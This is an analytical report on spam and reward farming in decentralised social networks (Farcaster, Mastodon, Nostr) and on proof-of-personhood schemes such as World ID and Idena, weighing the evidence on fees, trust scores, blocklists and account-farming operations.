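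This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reward. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assumption is probably wrong if the groups were already diverging before week zero. The researchers checked the four earlier weeks and rejected a comparison if the groups differed significantly in more than one of them. They tested nine kinds of activity against eight kinds of reward and against linking a wallet, and 12 of the 81 comparisons failed the check.

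| Reward | Posts written | Likes received | Reposts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEGEN tips | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| HIGHER tips | Rose | No clear change | No clear change |
| MOXIE tips | Rose | No clear change | No clear change |
| TN100X tips | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |
| USDC tips | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| DEGEN programme | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
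| MOXIE programme | Rose, but failed the check | No clear change | Fell |
| Official USDC programme | No clear change | Rose | Fell |

Three of the five tokens led people to post more. No reward led other people to repost recipients more often, and all three programmes reduced reposts. Yang and colleagues treat likes and reposts as signs of quality, and suggest that people who expected payment wrote more posts but fewer that others wanted to share.

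The fall in reposts depends on whether the analysis adjusts for people's other activity. The first version found that rewards increased most kinds of activity. The researchers then adjusted for everything else each person did, including what they did after the reward, and many of the effects shrank or changed direction. If a reward leads somebody to post twice as often, and the extra posts attract extra reposts, adjusting for the number of posts removes those reposts from the estimate. The result is closer to comparing two people who post equally often, which is arguably the right comparison for quality. But adjusting for something the reward changed can also bias the estimate in either direction.

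Matching can't account for what people intended, either. Someone who decides to start farming rewards will post more and then receive one, while a match with the same history but without that plan carries on as before. The method would attribute the difference to the reward. In the official programme, the researchers could match only 7,217 of 28,181 recipients, and the rest may have behaved differently. With 81 comparisons, about four would also look significant by chance even if rewards had no effect.

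Likes are an especially doubtful measure of quality on a network where people can buy them from bots. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that likes and reposts also depend on how well connected an author is and when people see the post. The evidence that rewards increased posting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made posts worse.

A separate analysis of recipients alone compared how often they were paid with how much their behaviour changed. Doubling the number of DEGEN programme payments was associated with about nine more posts a week. This doesn't show that the payments caused the posts, because users who posted more also gave others more to nominate.

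### Tips from two bots

Tipping costs the sender money, unlike liking, but most tips in the token HIGHER were probably not a sign of quality. Yang and colleagues found that two bots sent 92.4% of them, giving out tiny amounts when people replied to something or entered a lottery. The average HIGHER tip was worth about seven cents, and 98% of recipients got less than a dollar in total.

Tipping in USDC also rose unusually sharply in the week of 3 March 2025, soon after the main app introduced its own wallet. That week, 9,023 people sent a USDC or other tip for the first time, but only 270 received one for the first time. The researchers suspect that promotions had encouraged people to send money so they could activate wallet features or qualify for free tokens. A filter that treated each tip as a recommendation would have counted lottery prizes and payments people made to try out their wallets.

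Tips contain some information that follows don't. In about a third of the pairs in which one user had tipped another, no follow connected the two users before or after the tip, even excluding the lottery bot. A filter could use such tips to find good newcomers whom nobody follows yet, if it ignored tips from bots and gave little weight to very small ones.

### Two scores for spam

Farcaster's main app, then called Warpcast, assigned accounts one of three spam labels and published the labels in a file. On 30 January 2025, it rated 242,780 accounts as likely to behave like spammers, 198,138 as possible spammers and 43,778 as unlikely to behave like spammers. Users with either of the first two labels complained that strangers no longer saw their mentions and that few people saw their replies.

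Warpcast defined spam as behaviour that deliberately sends other people notifications, benefits the author and annoys the recipients. Its examples included generic replies written by a language model and following accounts in bulk. The software considered an account's history and connections, the content of its messages, and actions other users had taken against it, such as muting or blocking. It didn't matter whether a person or a program ran the account.

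Neynar's score works in a similar way but gives each account a number from 0 to 1 that predicts how much the account adds to the network. Neynar stresses in its documentation that the score is "not proof of humanity". A bot that gives useful answers when asked can score higher than a person who spends all day reposting memes for rewards, while an account that posts slop should score low. This avoids wrongly treating all machine-written text as spam, but it doesn't help an app that wants to give each person one vote.

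Neynar's staff built the score by assigning scores to a set of accounts and training a model to predict them from public activity, including blockchain transactions. Neynar (2025) says that the training data leave out demographic information and the opinions people express. The model updates most scores weekly, but it updates scores for accounts less than 30 days old every hour, because good newcomers may leave if apps keep turning them away. To the extent that the score depends on who interacts with whom, it has the same limits as any reputation score based on connections.

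Other developers use the score in their own products. Neynar reports that some bots use it to decide whom to answer, apps such as Eggs and QR use it to decide who gets tokens, and the Base app uses it to filter notifications and replies. A wrong score can therefore affect someone in several apps.

Which accounts an app excludes depends on its threshold as well as their scores. New accounts start at 0.5, and Neynar suggests that developers begin with a threshold of 0.55, so an app that does so excludes every newcomer until good behaviour raises their score. In December 2024, about 27,500 accounts scored above 0.7 and 2,500 above 0.9. Around 42,000 people posted or replied on a typical day then, so an app with a threshold of 0.7 would have excluded many of them.

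Scores near the threshold can also change abruptly. In *Retraining Neynar User Score Algorithm*, Neynar's Valerie announced a new model that would be better at catching networks of bots and at recognising real people who use the small apps but rarely post. Over one weekend, about 20% of accounts would gain at least 0.1 and about 30% would lose at least 0.1. Most active accounts would change by less. A loss of 0.1 would take someone from 0.6 to below the suggested threshold, even if their behaviour had not changed. The changes may well have been improvements, but if so, the previous model had misjudged many accounts.

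### Fake likes in February 2025

ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, complained in February 2025 that bots were producing many likes and reposts on Farcaster. In a published analysis, Warpcast's team examined one of the flagged accounts, @frostnymphs. The account, created at about 2 p.m. on 2 February, had made many posts and reactions within a short time.

An operator can notice this without reading any of the posts. A rule could hold back the likes of any new account that reacts to 50 posts in its first hour, however well its posts are written. The bot's owner could respond by spreading the same activity over a month. The owner would pay no extra fees, because the registration lasts a year, but each account could sell fewer likes in that month.

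Operators can also reduce the harm without identifying every bot. If an app counts only likes from accounts with a good score, as the Base app does for its engagement figures, a thousand likes from new accounts don't make a post look popular. The same filter would protect a reward programme that pays for likes. But it gives farmers a reason to obtain accounts with good scores. One Farcaster user suggested that people with a bad label buy an account with a clean one on a marketplace.

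The history of @frostnymphs shows how one fake account behaved, and ZachXBT chose that account because it looked suspicious. We can't infer from its history what share of fake likes Warpcast's software was catching, or how many genuine newcomers had an equally busy first day.

### Should the rules be secret?

Warpcast published its labels but not the exact rules behind them, and Neynar does much the same with its scores. Neynar argues that if it revealed the algorithm, people would game it and the score would lose its purpose. Spamming is cheap and the rewards can be large, so people have a strong incentive to study whatever Neynar discloses.

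Users the software had mislabelled found this infuriating. They didn't know what they had done wrong, so they exchanged theories. Some advised others to repost less and to stop greeting strangers with "gm", short for "good morning". Others warned non-native English speakers against correcting their posts with ChatGPT, which might make them sound like bots. Farcaster's co-founder had to explain that reposting wasn't bad in itself. A few people left the network over their labels. Complaining was also difficult, since the app could hide a labelled user's message from the staff who might correct the label, and people were told to find a friend to appeal for them.

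Secrecy also hides decisions about what counts as farming. After the organisers of DEGEN banned some artists from a round of rewards, another user pointed out that artists naturally support one another's work, but that a circle of people tipping each other looks like a farming ring from outside. The same group can fit both descriptions. If the rule were public, the artists could at least argue about what should count as farming.

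Yang and colleagues offer some evidence for the operators' side. Under MOXIE's public formula, an average of only 7.6% of each week's recipients were new, compared with 48% under Farcaster's secret formula. Payments were also more concentrated under MOXIE. The researchers think that experienced users optimised their behaviour for the public formula and crowded out newcomers.

However, the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of the programmes' design and age. MOXIE gave extra points to people who locked up tokens, which favoured the rich whether or not the formula was public. It also paid daily for about 30 weeks, while the data cover only the first ten weeks or so of the official programme. The share of new recipients tends to fall as a programme gets older, because more of the eligible people have already been paid. Under DEGEN's nominations, that share fell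 from 59% in late April 2024 to about 16% by June and July.

Keeping the formula secret also hinders a determined farmer less than an ordinary user. Anyone can look up an account's Neynar score, so a farmer could open 100 accounts for about $20, have a language model run each one differently, and watch the hourly updates to learn which behaviour raises the score. A person with one account and a weekly update can't experiment like that. The hourly updates that help good newcomers also make it easier for farmers to run these tests.

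Yang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which operators publish some parts of a scoring system for outsiders to check, keep other parts private and change the formula regularly. Quilcast gives users more control by publishing the raw scores from its own spam model, Laya, and letting each reader choose the score at which the app labels or hides a post. A reader who wants to hear from strangers can set a lenient threshold without knowing how the model works.

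There is almost no independent evidence of how accurate the account scores and spam labels are. Neynar checks how closely its model reproduces the scores that its staff assigned, including for accounts held back from training, but hasn't published the results. Even a perfect match would show only that the model agrees with Neynar's staff. Neynar doesn't report precision or recall, and Warpcast didn't report them when it released its spam labels. One Farcaster user compared four public rankings of accounts, including Neynar's, and reported that they were highly correlated. But rankings based on similar activity can make the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't test the spam labels.

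Warpcast's figures show why even a fairly accurate filter could cause so much resentment. It gave 440,918 accounts, or 91%, one of the two worse labels. If 95% of those labels were right and every account with the best label deserved it, the app would still have mislabelled about 22,000 good accounts, a third of all the good accounts on the network. Outsiders could have estimated the real share of correct labels by taking random accounts from each category and having several people read their posts without seeing the labels. They wouldn't have needed Warpcast's permission, because the posts and the label file were public.

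## Observations of server and relay admission on Mastodon and Nostr

On Mastodon and Nostr, many separate operators, often volunteers, decide whom to admit and whose posts to carry. Neither network has a company whose filters cover most of it, as Bluesky and Neynar do on their networks. Researchers can see which Mastodon servers publish their blocks and which Nostr relays charge, but they rarely learn whom an operator turned away.

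### Who gets an account on Mastodon

According to Mastodon, a server's administrator can choose open, approval-based or invite-only registration. On an open server, anyone who fills in the form and confirms an email address gets an account. On an approval-based server, the form can also ask why the applicant wants to join, and the account works only after a moderator accepts it. An invite-only server has no public form, so newcomers need an invitation link. Fedi.Tips reports that invitations still work when registration is closed, so an administrator can admit friends while keeping strangers out.

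Screening new accounts takes moderators' time, and much of the benefit goes to other servers, because an account can reply to people on any server that hasn't blocked it. In October 2026 a moderator of The Wandering Shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), urged moderators elsewhere to adopt moderated sign-ups. Darius Kazemi argues that doing so is in administrators' own interest, because an open server will need more computing power than its owner expects, admit people who don't fit in and end up hosting spammers.

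Appeals like these can't reach an administrator who has stopped checking the server, so Mastodon automatically closes registration if nobody with moderator permissions has been active for a week. The Mastodon developer renchap calls this "highly effective" but gives no figures. *FEP-e4de*, a proposal for ActivityPub software in general, also argues for closing registration on unattended servers, which otherwise become cheap infrastructure for spam. The rule stops new accounts, but spammers who registered before the closure can keep posting.

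GoToSocial, another program for running an ActivityPub server, doesn't offer open registration. An administrator must approve every application, and the form closes when 20 are waiting or when 10 have been approved within 24 hours, according to GoToSocial's *New Account Sign-Ups*. The daily limit works however well the applications are written. The queue limit is easier to abuse, since anyone who submits 20 plausible applications can close the form to everyone else until a moderator deals with them.

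A language model can write an application for almost nothing, but a moderator still has to read it. Michael Szell (2026), who helps run the server datasci.social, reported in August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks, and blamed AI bots. The server added a rule that only humans may join, which Szell expected the bots to ignore. One operator's count of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded. It also doesn't show whether a language model was involved, since a simple script can fill in a form.

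Moderators can still look for patterns across applications. During a wave of bulk registrations in September 2026, one administrator held every username containing "bp" for approval and rejected dozens by hand. He then blocked requests from the programming library the attacker's script seemed to use, which stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. But IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), from a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, warned that the attacker quickly got around each countermeasure. Spiegel's *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* (2026) quotes a notice from Mastodon's engineers saying that a remedy would probably require deep changes to sign-up that might break registration from existing apps.

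Admission checks don't stop a spammer who takes over an account that has already passed them. IFTAS's *“share.google” Spam* (2026) describes a campaign that did this in October.

### Lists of servers to block

Other servers can protect themselves by blocking the server that admitted the spammer. When an administrator suspends a server, Mastodon applies the suspension to its existing and future accounts, so a spammer who owns the server has to pay for another domain name instead of opening more accounts there. The administrator can instead reject only the server's images and other files.

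New administrators often don't know which servers to block, so IFTAS publishes lists for them. In its *deprecation notice cariad domain observatory transition* (July 2026), IFTAS announced that it was closing the web service for CARIAD, its list of widely blocked servers, and told administrators to stop using the service immediately because it was broken. IFTAS replaced the single CARIAD file with three, scheduled the old one for retirement on 30 September, and added a combined file called Omnibus.

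| List | Which servers are on it |
|---|---|
| CARIAD | Those blocked by at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the servers IFTAS observes, depending on the file |
| Do Not Interact | Those that IFTAS's reviewers consider a significant risk |
| Abandoned and Unmanaged | Dedicated spam services, abandoned servers that still accept new accounts, and servers that refuse to delete reported spammers |
| Omnibus | All of the above, using CARIAD's 51% file |

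For CARIAD, IFTAS picks established servers that already block others and whose blocks affect about half of all Mastodon accounts, and it gives each of these sources equal weight. When IFTAS described the method, no server was blocked by every source, and fewer than 10% of the blocks it observed were shared by more than half of the sources. The 51% file therefore leaves out most of the servers that at least one source blocks. IFTAS warns that its sources are mostly large servers in North America, Western Europe and Southeast Asia, which tend not to block one another but block small servers more readily. It also says that CARIAD doesn't protect marginalised communities.

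Importing these files can also inflate the agreement they are based on. If 51 of 100 observed servers block a particular server and the other 49 then import the 51% file, agreement rises to 100%. The blocked server then enters the 80% file, even though none of those 49 administrators has examined it. IFTAS anticipated that sources might copy CARIAD and promised to watch for it. The new files make this problem worse, because an administrator who picks the 80% file presumably wants stronger independent agreement.

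A domain can be widely blocked for reasons other than spam. IFTAS warned administrators in *CARIAD Denylist* that the list included threads.net, the domain of Meta's Threads, because so many servers had blocked it. Administrators who wanted to exchange posts with Threads had to make an exception before importing the whole file.

The Abandoned and Unmanaged list deals with spam more directly, but slowly. IFTAS first reports spam accounts to the server. If nothing happens, it contacts the administrator on the network and then by email, waiting a week after each step. IFTAS's *Abandoned and Unmanaged Domain (AUD) Denylist* sets a minimum of 22 days for this process, although a server with no published contact details may be listed sooner. IFTAS may recommend only a limit if real people still use the server, and a suspension if it mostly hosts bots. The delay gives administrators who are on holiday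 time to respond, but it also gives the bicycle shop three weeks to post from a neglected server before the list can stop it.

Mistaken entries could last a long time, since IFTAS says it is highly unlikely ever to retract an entry on this list. It says much the same in *Do Not Interact (DNI) Denylist*. Appeals are free for both lists, but must be in English and come from an email address published on the server. IFTAS's detailed documentation of these procedures doesn't estimate how many entries are wrong or how much spam a server avoids by importing them. The lists also can't cover servers that have just opened. IFTAS says the rapid growth in new domains has greatly increased volunteers' workload, and it is developing reputation signals for servers nobody has dealt with before.

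### A year of blocks between servers

*On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) combines a snapshot of follows between 5,413 Mastodon servers with daily records of which servers blocked which, from August 2023 to July 2024. Of these servers, 932 blocked at least one other, and 4,848 were blocked by at least one server. The study included only servers that appeared in both datasets, so we can't infer that nine in ten of all Mastodon servers are blocked somewhere.

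The study counts an average of 45,000 blocks a day. Because the data come from daily blocklists, most of these blocks were probably carried over from earlier days. Blocks made up about 16% of the active links between servers in the first months and about 10% in the last four months.

To see how stable the network was, the researchers classified each pair of servers by whether each one followed, blocked or ignored the other. From one day to the next, 98.6% of pairs stayed the same. The researchers then calculated how often pairs moved between these states and tested whether the moves would leave the share of pairs in each state unchanged. The shares fluctuated too much for that from day to day, but the moves came close to balancing over periods of about 20 days or more. New blocks and removed blocks roughly balanced, even though the servers involved kept changing.

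This is weaker evidence about connectivity than it seems, because the researchers had only one snapshot of follows and treated them as fixed all year, which makes the network look more stable. They also couldn't measure how many follows people lost when one server suspended another. The number of blocks that servers gave and received also followed a stable pattern, and that result doesn't depend on the snapshot.

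Simulations modelled the spread of information within and between two groups of servers. The first group contained every server that blocked others, and the second contained servers that were blocked but did not block any others. Within a group, a server with a piece of news passed it to each neighbour with a set probability. A server took up news from the other group only if a large enough share of its neighbours already had it.

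With the probability set to 1, news from the blocking group reached about 96% of that group, while news from the blocked group reached about 80% of its own. As the researchers raised the share of neighbours needed, news from blocked servers soon stopped reaching the blocking group, while news travelling the other way was less affected. When they turned every block into an open connection, news spread further overall, but the two groups remained partly separate because of who followed whom. The blocking servers' advantage in spreading news also grew, so their blocks had been limiting their own reach.

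Arregui-García and colleagues conclude that independent decisions effectively isolate servers that break the network's norms. Their simulations are weak evidence about spam because they treat a scam link and a news story alike, and count a server with one hostile neighbour as blocked. Some of the separation also comes from the assumption that news needs extra support to cross between groups. Turning every block into a connection also assumes that people on both servers would otherwise have followed each other, which seems unlikely for a server full of bots.

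The paper cites one study of what happened after servers blocked other servers. Activity on the blocked servers fell, but the toxicity of their posts didn't change significantly. That study didn't measure spam either.

### Relays that anyone can walk around

Anyone can create a Nostr key pair for free, so only relays and readers' apps can filter posts. A relay can reject a post instead of storing it, and an app can hide it. Users can easily get around one relay by sending the same post to many others.

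*An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network* (Wei and Tyson, 2024) measured how widely posts are copied across Nostr relays. The study collected 17.8 million posts from 712 relays, covering July to December 2023, and found each post on an average of 34.6 relays. Even without the 30 relays that held the most posts, more than 90% of posts were still available on at least one other relay. The paper presents this as resistance to censorship, but it also means that a relay does little to remove spam from the network by refusing it.

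The simplest admission rule is a rate limit. The relay operator jb55 allowed six posts a minute, enough for a spammer to send 8,640 a day, and said a trickle of spam still got through. jb55 planned to ban internet addresses that tried to post too often, and doubted that filtering by content would work against the spam of the time. The rate of attempts doesn't depend on who wrote the text, but a spammer can spread posts over many addresses. jb55 didn't report how much spam either method stopped.

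Relays can also require proof of work or payment. Payment is the stronger barrier, because proof of work at a difficulty users would tolerate costs a spammer very little, as calculated earlier.

### What paid relays charge and earn

Of the 712 relays, 87 (about 12%) charged for admission. Wei and Tyson left out the few that charged people to read. About 35% of the paid relays asked for less than 1,000 satoshis, then worth around 45 cents, and 15% asked for more than 10,000, or about $4.50. (The paper gives the second figure as $45, which doesn't match its own exchange rate.) Wei and Tyson think the smallest fees are meant to keep spammers out, since they would hardly cover the cost of a server.

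A 45-cent fee adds about two cents to the cost of each post if the operator removes the spammer after 20 posts. By the earlier estimates, that would stop a reply that earns one cent but not a fraud that earns ten. The calculation assumes that the spammer needs this relay. If the bicycle owner also reads from a free relay, the shop can reach her there without paying the fee.

Wei and Tyson estimated whether relays could support themselves by comparing their income with the price of hosting a Mastodon server of similar size. They counted tips to operators as income and, for paid relays, added the admission fee multiplied by the number of active users. Nearly two-thirds of all relays received no tips. About 95% of free relays couldn't cover their costs, while most paid relays with 50 to 1,000 users could.

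These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Just over half of the tips had no disclosed amount, but admission is a one-time fee, and some of the active users had probably paid before July. A relay may also cost less to run than a Mastodon server, since it does less work. One relay operator, Ryan, pays $25 a year for a small rented server, which 56 newcomers paying 45 cents each would cover. We can't infer the cost of a busy public relay from one operator's bill, but a relay with no income from tips loses money whatever its server costs.

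Between October and December 2023, a fifth of Nostr relays were offline more than 40% of the time, mostly because they had shut down for good. Losing money didn't necessarily make a relay unreliable, as outages on free and paid relays lasted about equally long. Wei and Tyson suggest that enthusiasm keeps many free relays running.

The study didn't measure spam, so we don't know whether paid relays carried less of it. It counted 1.56 million active users by their keys, but one spammer can own thousands of keys. Newer data from Nostr Stats and nostr.watch don't show whose posts a relay rejected. Nostr Stats collects activity from dozens of public relays but leaves out private ones, and nostr.watch tracks which relays are online and how well they perform. Researchers could study rejections by sending harmless posts from new keys to every relay and recording the reasons given for any refusals.

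### Relays for friends of friends

A web-of-trust relay accepts posts only from accounts near its operator in the follow graph. Anthony Accioly (2025), who runs one, describes a common version in which the accounts the operator follows can post, and so can any account followed by at least three of them.

A bot can satisfy this rule by attracting follows from people the operator follows. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that it gains one follow for every 200 thoughtful replies. If the operator follows 300 people and the bot replies once to each, it has about a 19% chance of getting the required three follows. If the operator follows 1,000 people, the chance is about 88%, and the replies cost eight cents with a cheap model. A fixed threshold of three therefore becomes easier to meet as the operator follows more people.

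Accioly found that trusted people did follow bots, and unfollowed several of them for it. That is a harsh remedy, because unfollowing someone can also take away their right to post on the relay. Accioly proposed borrowing graded trust from PGP, an encryption program whose users vouch for one another's keys:

- Most people the operator follows would have marginal trust, and it would still take three of them to admit a stranger.
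- A few careful people would have full trust, and a follow from any one of them would be enough.
- People known to follow bots could keep posting, but their follows would no longer count.

Reports of spam would work the same way, so one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people could get an account banned. The third level would fix the problem Accioly had noticed without punishing a friend for carelessness. Full trust makes it easier for a newcomer to get in, but a bot then has to fool only one person. Three marginally trusted users who dislike somebody could also have them banned. Accioly proposed this without testing it, so there is no evidence of how many bots or newcomers it would admit.

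Other relays make people responsible for those they let in. Pyramid, written by fiatjaf, gives each member a fixed number of invitations and holds them responsible for everyone they invite, directly or through others, according to OpenSats' *Web of Trust*. The operator can remove a member and everyone who joined through them in one step. If a spammer gets in and invites 50 fake accounts, they can all be removed together, though honest people invited by the same member may be removed too. Inviting someone is also a more deliberate act than following them.

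### Scores from Vertex and Relatr

Apps can do similar filtering for each reader. Several Nostr apps, including Amethyst and Damus, use the follow graph to hide or demote posts from outside the reader's circle. Some calculate the scores used for this filtering themselves, and others get them from a service.

Vertex, one such service, calculates PageRank over Nostr's follow graph, either for the whole network or from one user's position. An app sends a query and gets back a signed answer, which it can use to filter spam, suggest accounts to follow or rank search results. OpenSats says the signature lets apps verify an answer without trusting the server that hosts it. The signature can prove that Vertex sent the answer and that nobody altered it, but not that the calculation was right. Unlike the score calculated from a genuine user's position, the network-wide score gives weight to fake accounts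 that no genuine user follows.

Relatr gives each account a trust score that combines its distance in the follow graph with checks on its profile, such as whether it has a verified name at a web domain or an address for receiving Bitcoin payments. These checks can help a genuine newcomer stand out, but a spammer who owns one domain can issue names to any number of accounts. Anyone can run a copy of Relatr, and each copy calculates scores from one chosen user's position in the graph, so two operators can give the same account different scores. Relatr publishes its scores in a standard Nostr format, NIP-85, that apps can read without repeating the calculation.

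OpenSats writes that a spammer with ten thousand fake followers still can't reach a user whose own contacts haven't vouched for any of them. That agrees with the formal results on personalised scores, but it leaves out the case where a user's contact follows a bot, as Accioly's did. OpenSats describes how the services work but doesn't report their precision or recall. To measure these, people would have to judge a sample of accounts from several readers' positions, since an account one reader doesn't know may belong to another reader's colleague.

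These filters also shut out newcomers. The stranger who wants to ask about restoring bicycles can't post to a web-of-trust relay, and an app that filters by follows may hide the question even if a free relay stores it. A paid relay would accept it for perhaps 45 cents, but only people who read from that relay could see it. Pyramid has a separate inbox for replies from outsiders, but it accepts only people within two steps of its members in the follow graph, so a complete stranger still couldn't use it.

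## Trials of one-person-one-account schemes

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a person who holds no other account in the scheme. A network can use it to count the people behind its accounts, which it can't do with fees or trust scores. It could also keep out a spammer whom moderators had already removed, however easy it became to create accounts and generate text. Douceur's theorem implies that this requires either a trusted authority or a test that everyone takes at the same time, and designers have tried both.

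### Proving that you are new without saying who you are

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two main requirements for a scheme that protects privacy. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use the credential to trace what its holder does online. One common way to meet both has four steps:

1. A woman enrols by showing the issuer some evidence, such as an eye scan or a passport. Her phone generates a long random secret and keeps it.
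2. The issuer compares the evidence with its records of everyone already enrolled, and turns her away if it finds a match.
3. If she is new, her phone sends the issuer a hash of the secret, and the issuer adds the hash to a public list. The secret now works as her credential.
4. When she joins a forum, her phone hashes the secret together with the forum's name to make her pseudonym there. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that the secret behind the pseudonym matches some entry on the list without revealing which one.

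If a user tries to join the same forum twice, her phone produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse the second account. At another forum she gets a different pseudonym. Nobody can connect the two without her secret, even if both forums and the issuer pool their records. Moderators can keep her out of a forum by banning her pseudonym there, without learning her name.

The weak point of these schemes is that anyone who obtains a holder's secret can pass as its owner. The issuer checks a body or a document, but the forum checks only that someone has the secret. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire, or holders to verify themselves again at intervals. *BioBind* (2026) proposes a way to bind the biometric duplicate check to the later anonymous login.

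### Four kinds of evidence

World ID, which began as Worldcoin, tells people apart by their irises. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and turns the picture into a code, which World compares with the codes it already has. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that the scheme had enrolled more than three million people by the end of 2023. The "Proof of Human" credential still required a visit to an Orb in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

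A biometric check gets harder as the scheme grows, because it has to distinguish each newcomer from everyone already enrolled. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per billion comparisons, about one honest newcomer in 330 would falsely match someone if three million people were enrolled, rising to about 19 in 20 if three billion were.

BrightID users vouch for one another by confirming their connections, and software searches the resulting network for clusters that seem fake. Nobody has to supply a name or a scan, but *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) notes that the guarantee is only as reliable as the connections and the detection of fake clusters. BrightID therefore has the same weaknesses as SybilRank and other defences based on social networks.

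Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, combines several kinds of evidence, which *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) lists as activity on ordinary websites and on blockchains, biometrics, and web-of-trust signals. People who can't or won't supply one kind can use another. But a spammer can maintain two sets of old website accounts as easily as an ordinary person can maintain one. Like an entry fee, such accounts show that someone spent time or money, but they don't show that the person has only one Passport.

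Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, required all participants to solve six puzzles in the same two minutes every one to three weeks, so that nobody could finish one account's test and then start on another's. Each puzzle, made by other participants, showed four pictures in two different orders, only one of which told a story, such as flour becoming dough and then pancakes. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that an unusually fast person could manage two accounts, or very rarely three, but they have only anecdotal evidence for this.

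### How operators took over accounts on Idena

Idena paid tokens to accounts that passed its verification test, and its designers expected people to sell their accounts. To discourage this, the software locked 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked tokens, which ended the account's verified status. Buyers risked losing both, because they could never be sure that the seller hadn't kept a copy of the key.

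Ohlhaver and colleagues studied Idena up to May 2022, using its public transaction records, community chats and private messages from operators that outsiders would not have seen. Two of the researchers, Nikulin and Berman, held Idena tokens, and Nikulin is a founder of the project. The study's main findings are unflattering to Idena, so these ties are a better reason to doubt its untested claim that bots never passed the puzzles in this period.

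The first sign of trouble on Idena was groups of accounts that sent their rewards to the same address at the same moment. Later, people found altered copies of Idena's software that hid the secret key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team of finding more than 500 people who would take the test, or recruit others to take it, for payment in local currency.

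Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned from $1.60 to $98 per session, with a median of $14, for about 15 minutes' work including setup. At the study's estimated hourly wages, that work was worth about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia. An operator who paid those wages could keep most of even the smallest reward, though the study doesn't establish what operators actually paid.

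In March 2021, Idena tried to bring these groups into the open by letting accounts officially join a pool. The pool's operator could run one node, a program that has to stay online to earn half of the rewards, on behalf of all its members. Each pool got a single vote. The change made pools visible, but it also made them cheaper to run. Let a pool have a accounts, each of which earns c for the puzzles and m for the node. A session costs t in people's time, and a node costs n. The pool's profit went from

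a(c + m − t − n) to a(c + m − t) − n

Suppose a pool has 100 accounts that each earn $2 in total, with made-up costs of $1.50 per account for time and $1 per node. The pool loses $50 a session before the change and makes $49 after it.

| Accounts | Share of accounts, June 2021 | Share of accounts, May 2022 | Share of rewards, May 2022 | Share of votes, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On their own | 62% | 27% | 18% | 89% |
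| In pools of more than 15 | 22% | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

The researchers manually examined the 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In every pool, the accounts acted simultaneously or one after another and their money flowed to the operator, which is consistent with the operator holding everyone's keys. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, which left 23 separate operators. In May 2022, these 23 controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts, an average of roughly 260 each, and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts. The total could be higher than 40% because the researchers didn't examine another 84 pools, which held 21.5% of the accounts.

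Idena's puzzles could show that a person was present for two minutes, but not who would control the account for the next two weeks. Buying an account was risky, so operators instead paid people for their time at each session. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. They argue that because Idena paid people to distinguish themselves from bots, better-informed people had a reason to hire them and use them like bots.

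It is less certain that the people solving the puzzles were being duped. Operators with about 14% of the accounts admitted to paying participants, and an Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking the test. For the rest, the researchers rely partly on having found no advertisements for managing people's keys and no complaints from participants about broken bargains. They would expect both if thousands of people had knowingly hired an operator. But people who were content with the arrangement wouldn't have complained either, and some operators said they were providing a service to willing customers. An operator with the keys to 260 verified accounts can post from all of them whatever their original owners understood, so the distinction hardly matters for spam filtering.

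The voting rule worked better than the rewards. Each pool had only one vote, so independent accounts kept 89% of the votes and could change how Idena paid people. A social network could likewise count all likes from a known pool as one. But Idena's operators joined pools openly because it saved them money, and Ohlhaver and colleagues expect future operators to hide their connections.

### When programs can solve the puzzles

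Idena's test counts people only if programs fail it, because one program can take thousands of tests at once. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) collected 11,674 puzzles from Idena's early sessions, whose pictures are still public. In the main experiment, one model described each picture in words and another chose the order that made sense. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 77.9% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A combination of 15 models reached 85.2%, while human participants had averaged 95.3%.

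Idena requires a score of 75% for "verified" status and 92% over at least 24 puzzles for its highest status, "human". The combined models would usually pass the lower threshold. If their mistakes were independent, they would also pass the higher one on the first 24 puzzles about 11% of the time. An attacker who obtained the invitations Idena requires for 1,000 accounts would get about 110 through. A person with the average human score would pass about 69% of the time, so raising the threshold would soon exclude many people.

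These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers left out OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o1, because of its cost and technical problems. Models have improved greatly since then, so a network that relied on such puzzles in 2026 would admit bots as well as people.

### What a rented identity costs a spammer

People can sell the credential they get from a biometric check. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from May 2023 about sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites who offered World App verifications obtained from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Another article that year mentioned an alleged price of $30. These reports don't establish how many credentials were sold or whether $30 was typical.

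Even so, $30 would be a serious expense for a spammer. If moderators remove the account after 20 posts, the $30 adds $1.50 to the cost of each post, while Farcaster's fee at launch would have added 35 cents. Better language models don't reduce this cost, because each new credential still requires a different person's eyes. But a credential produces a fresh pseudonym on every service, so a ban from one service doesn't affect the others. A spammer who uses the credential on ten services and makes 20 posts on each pays 15 cents a post.

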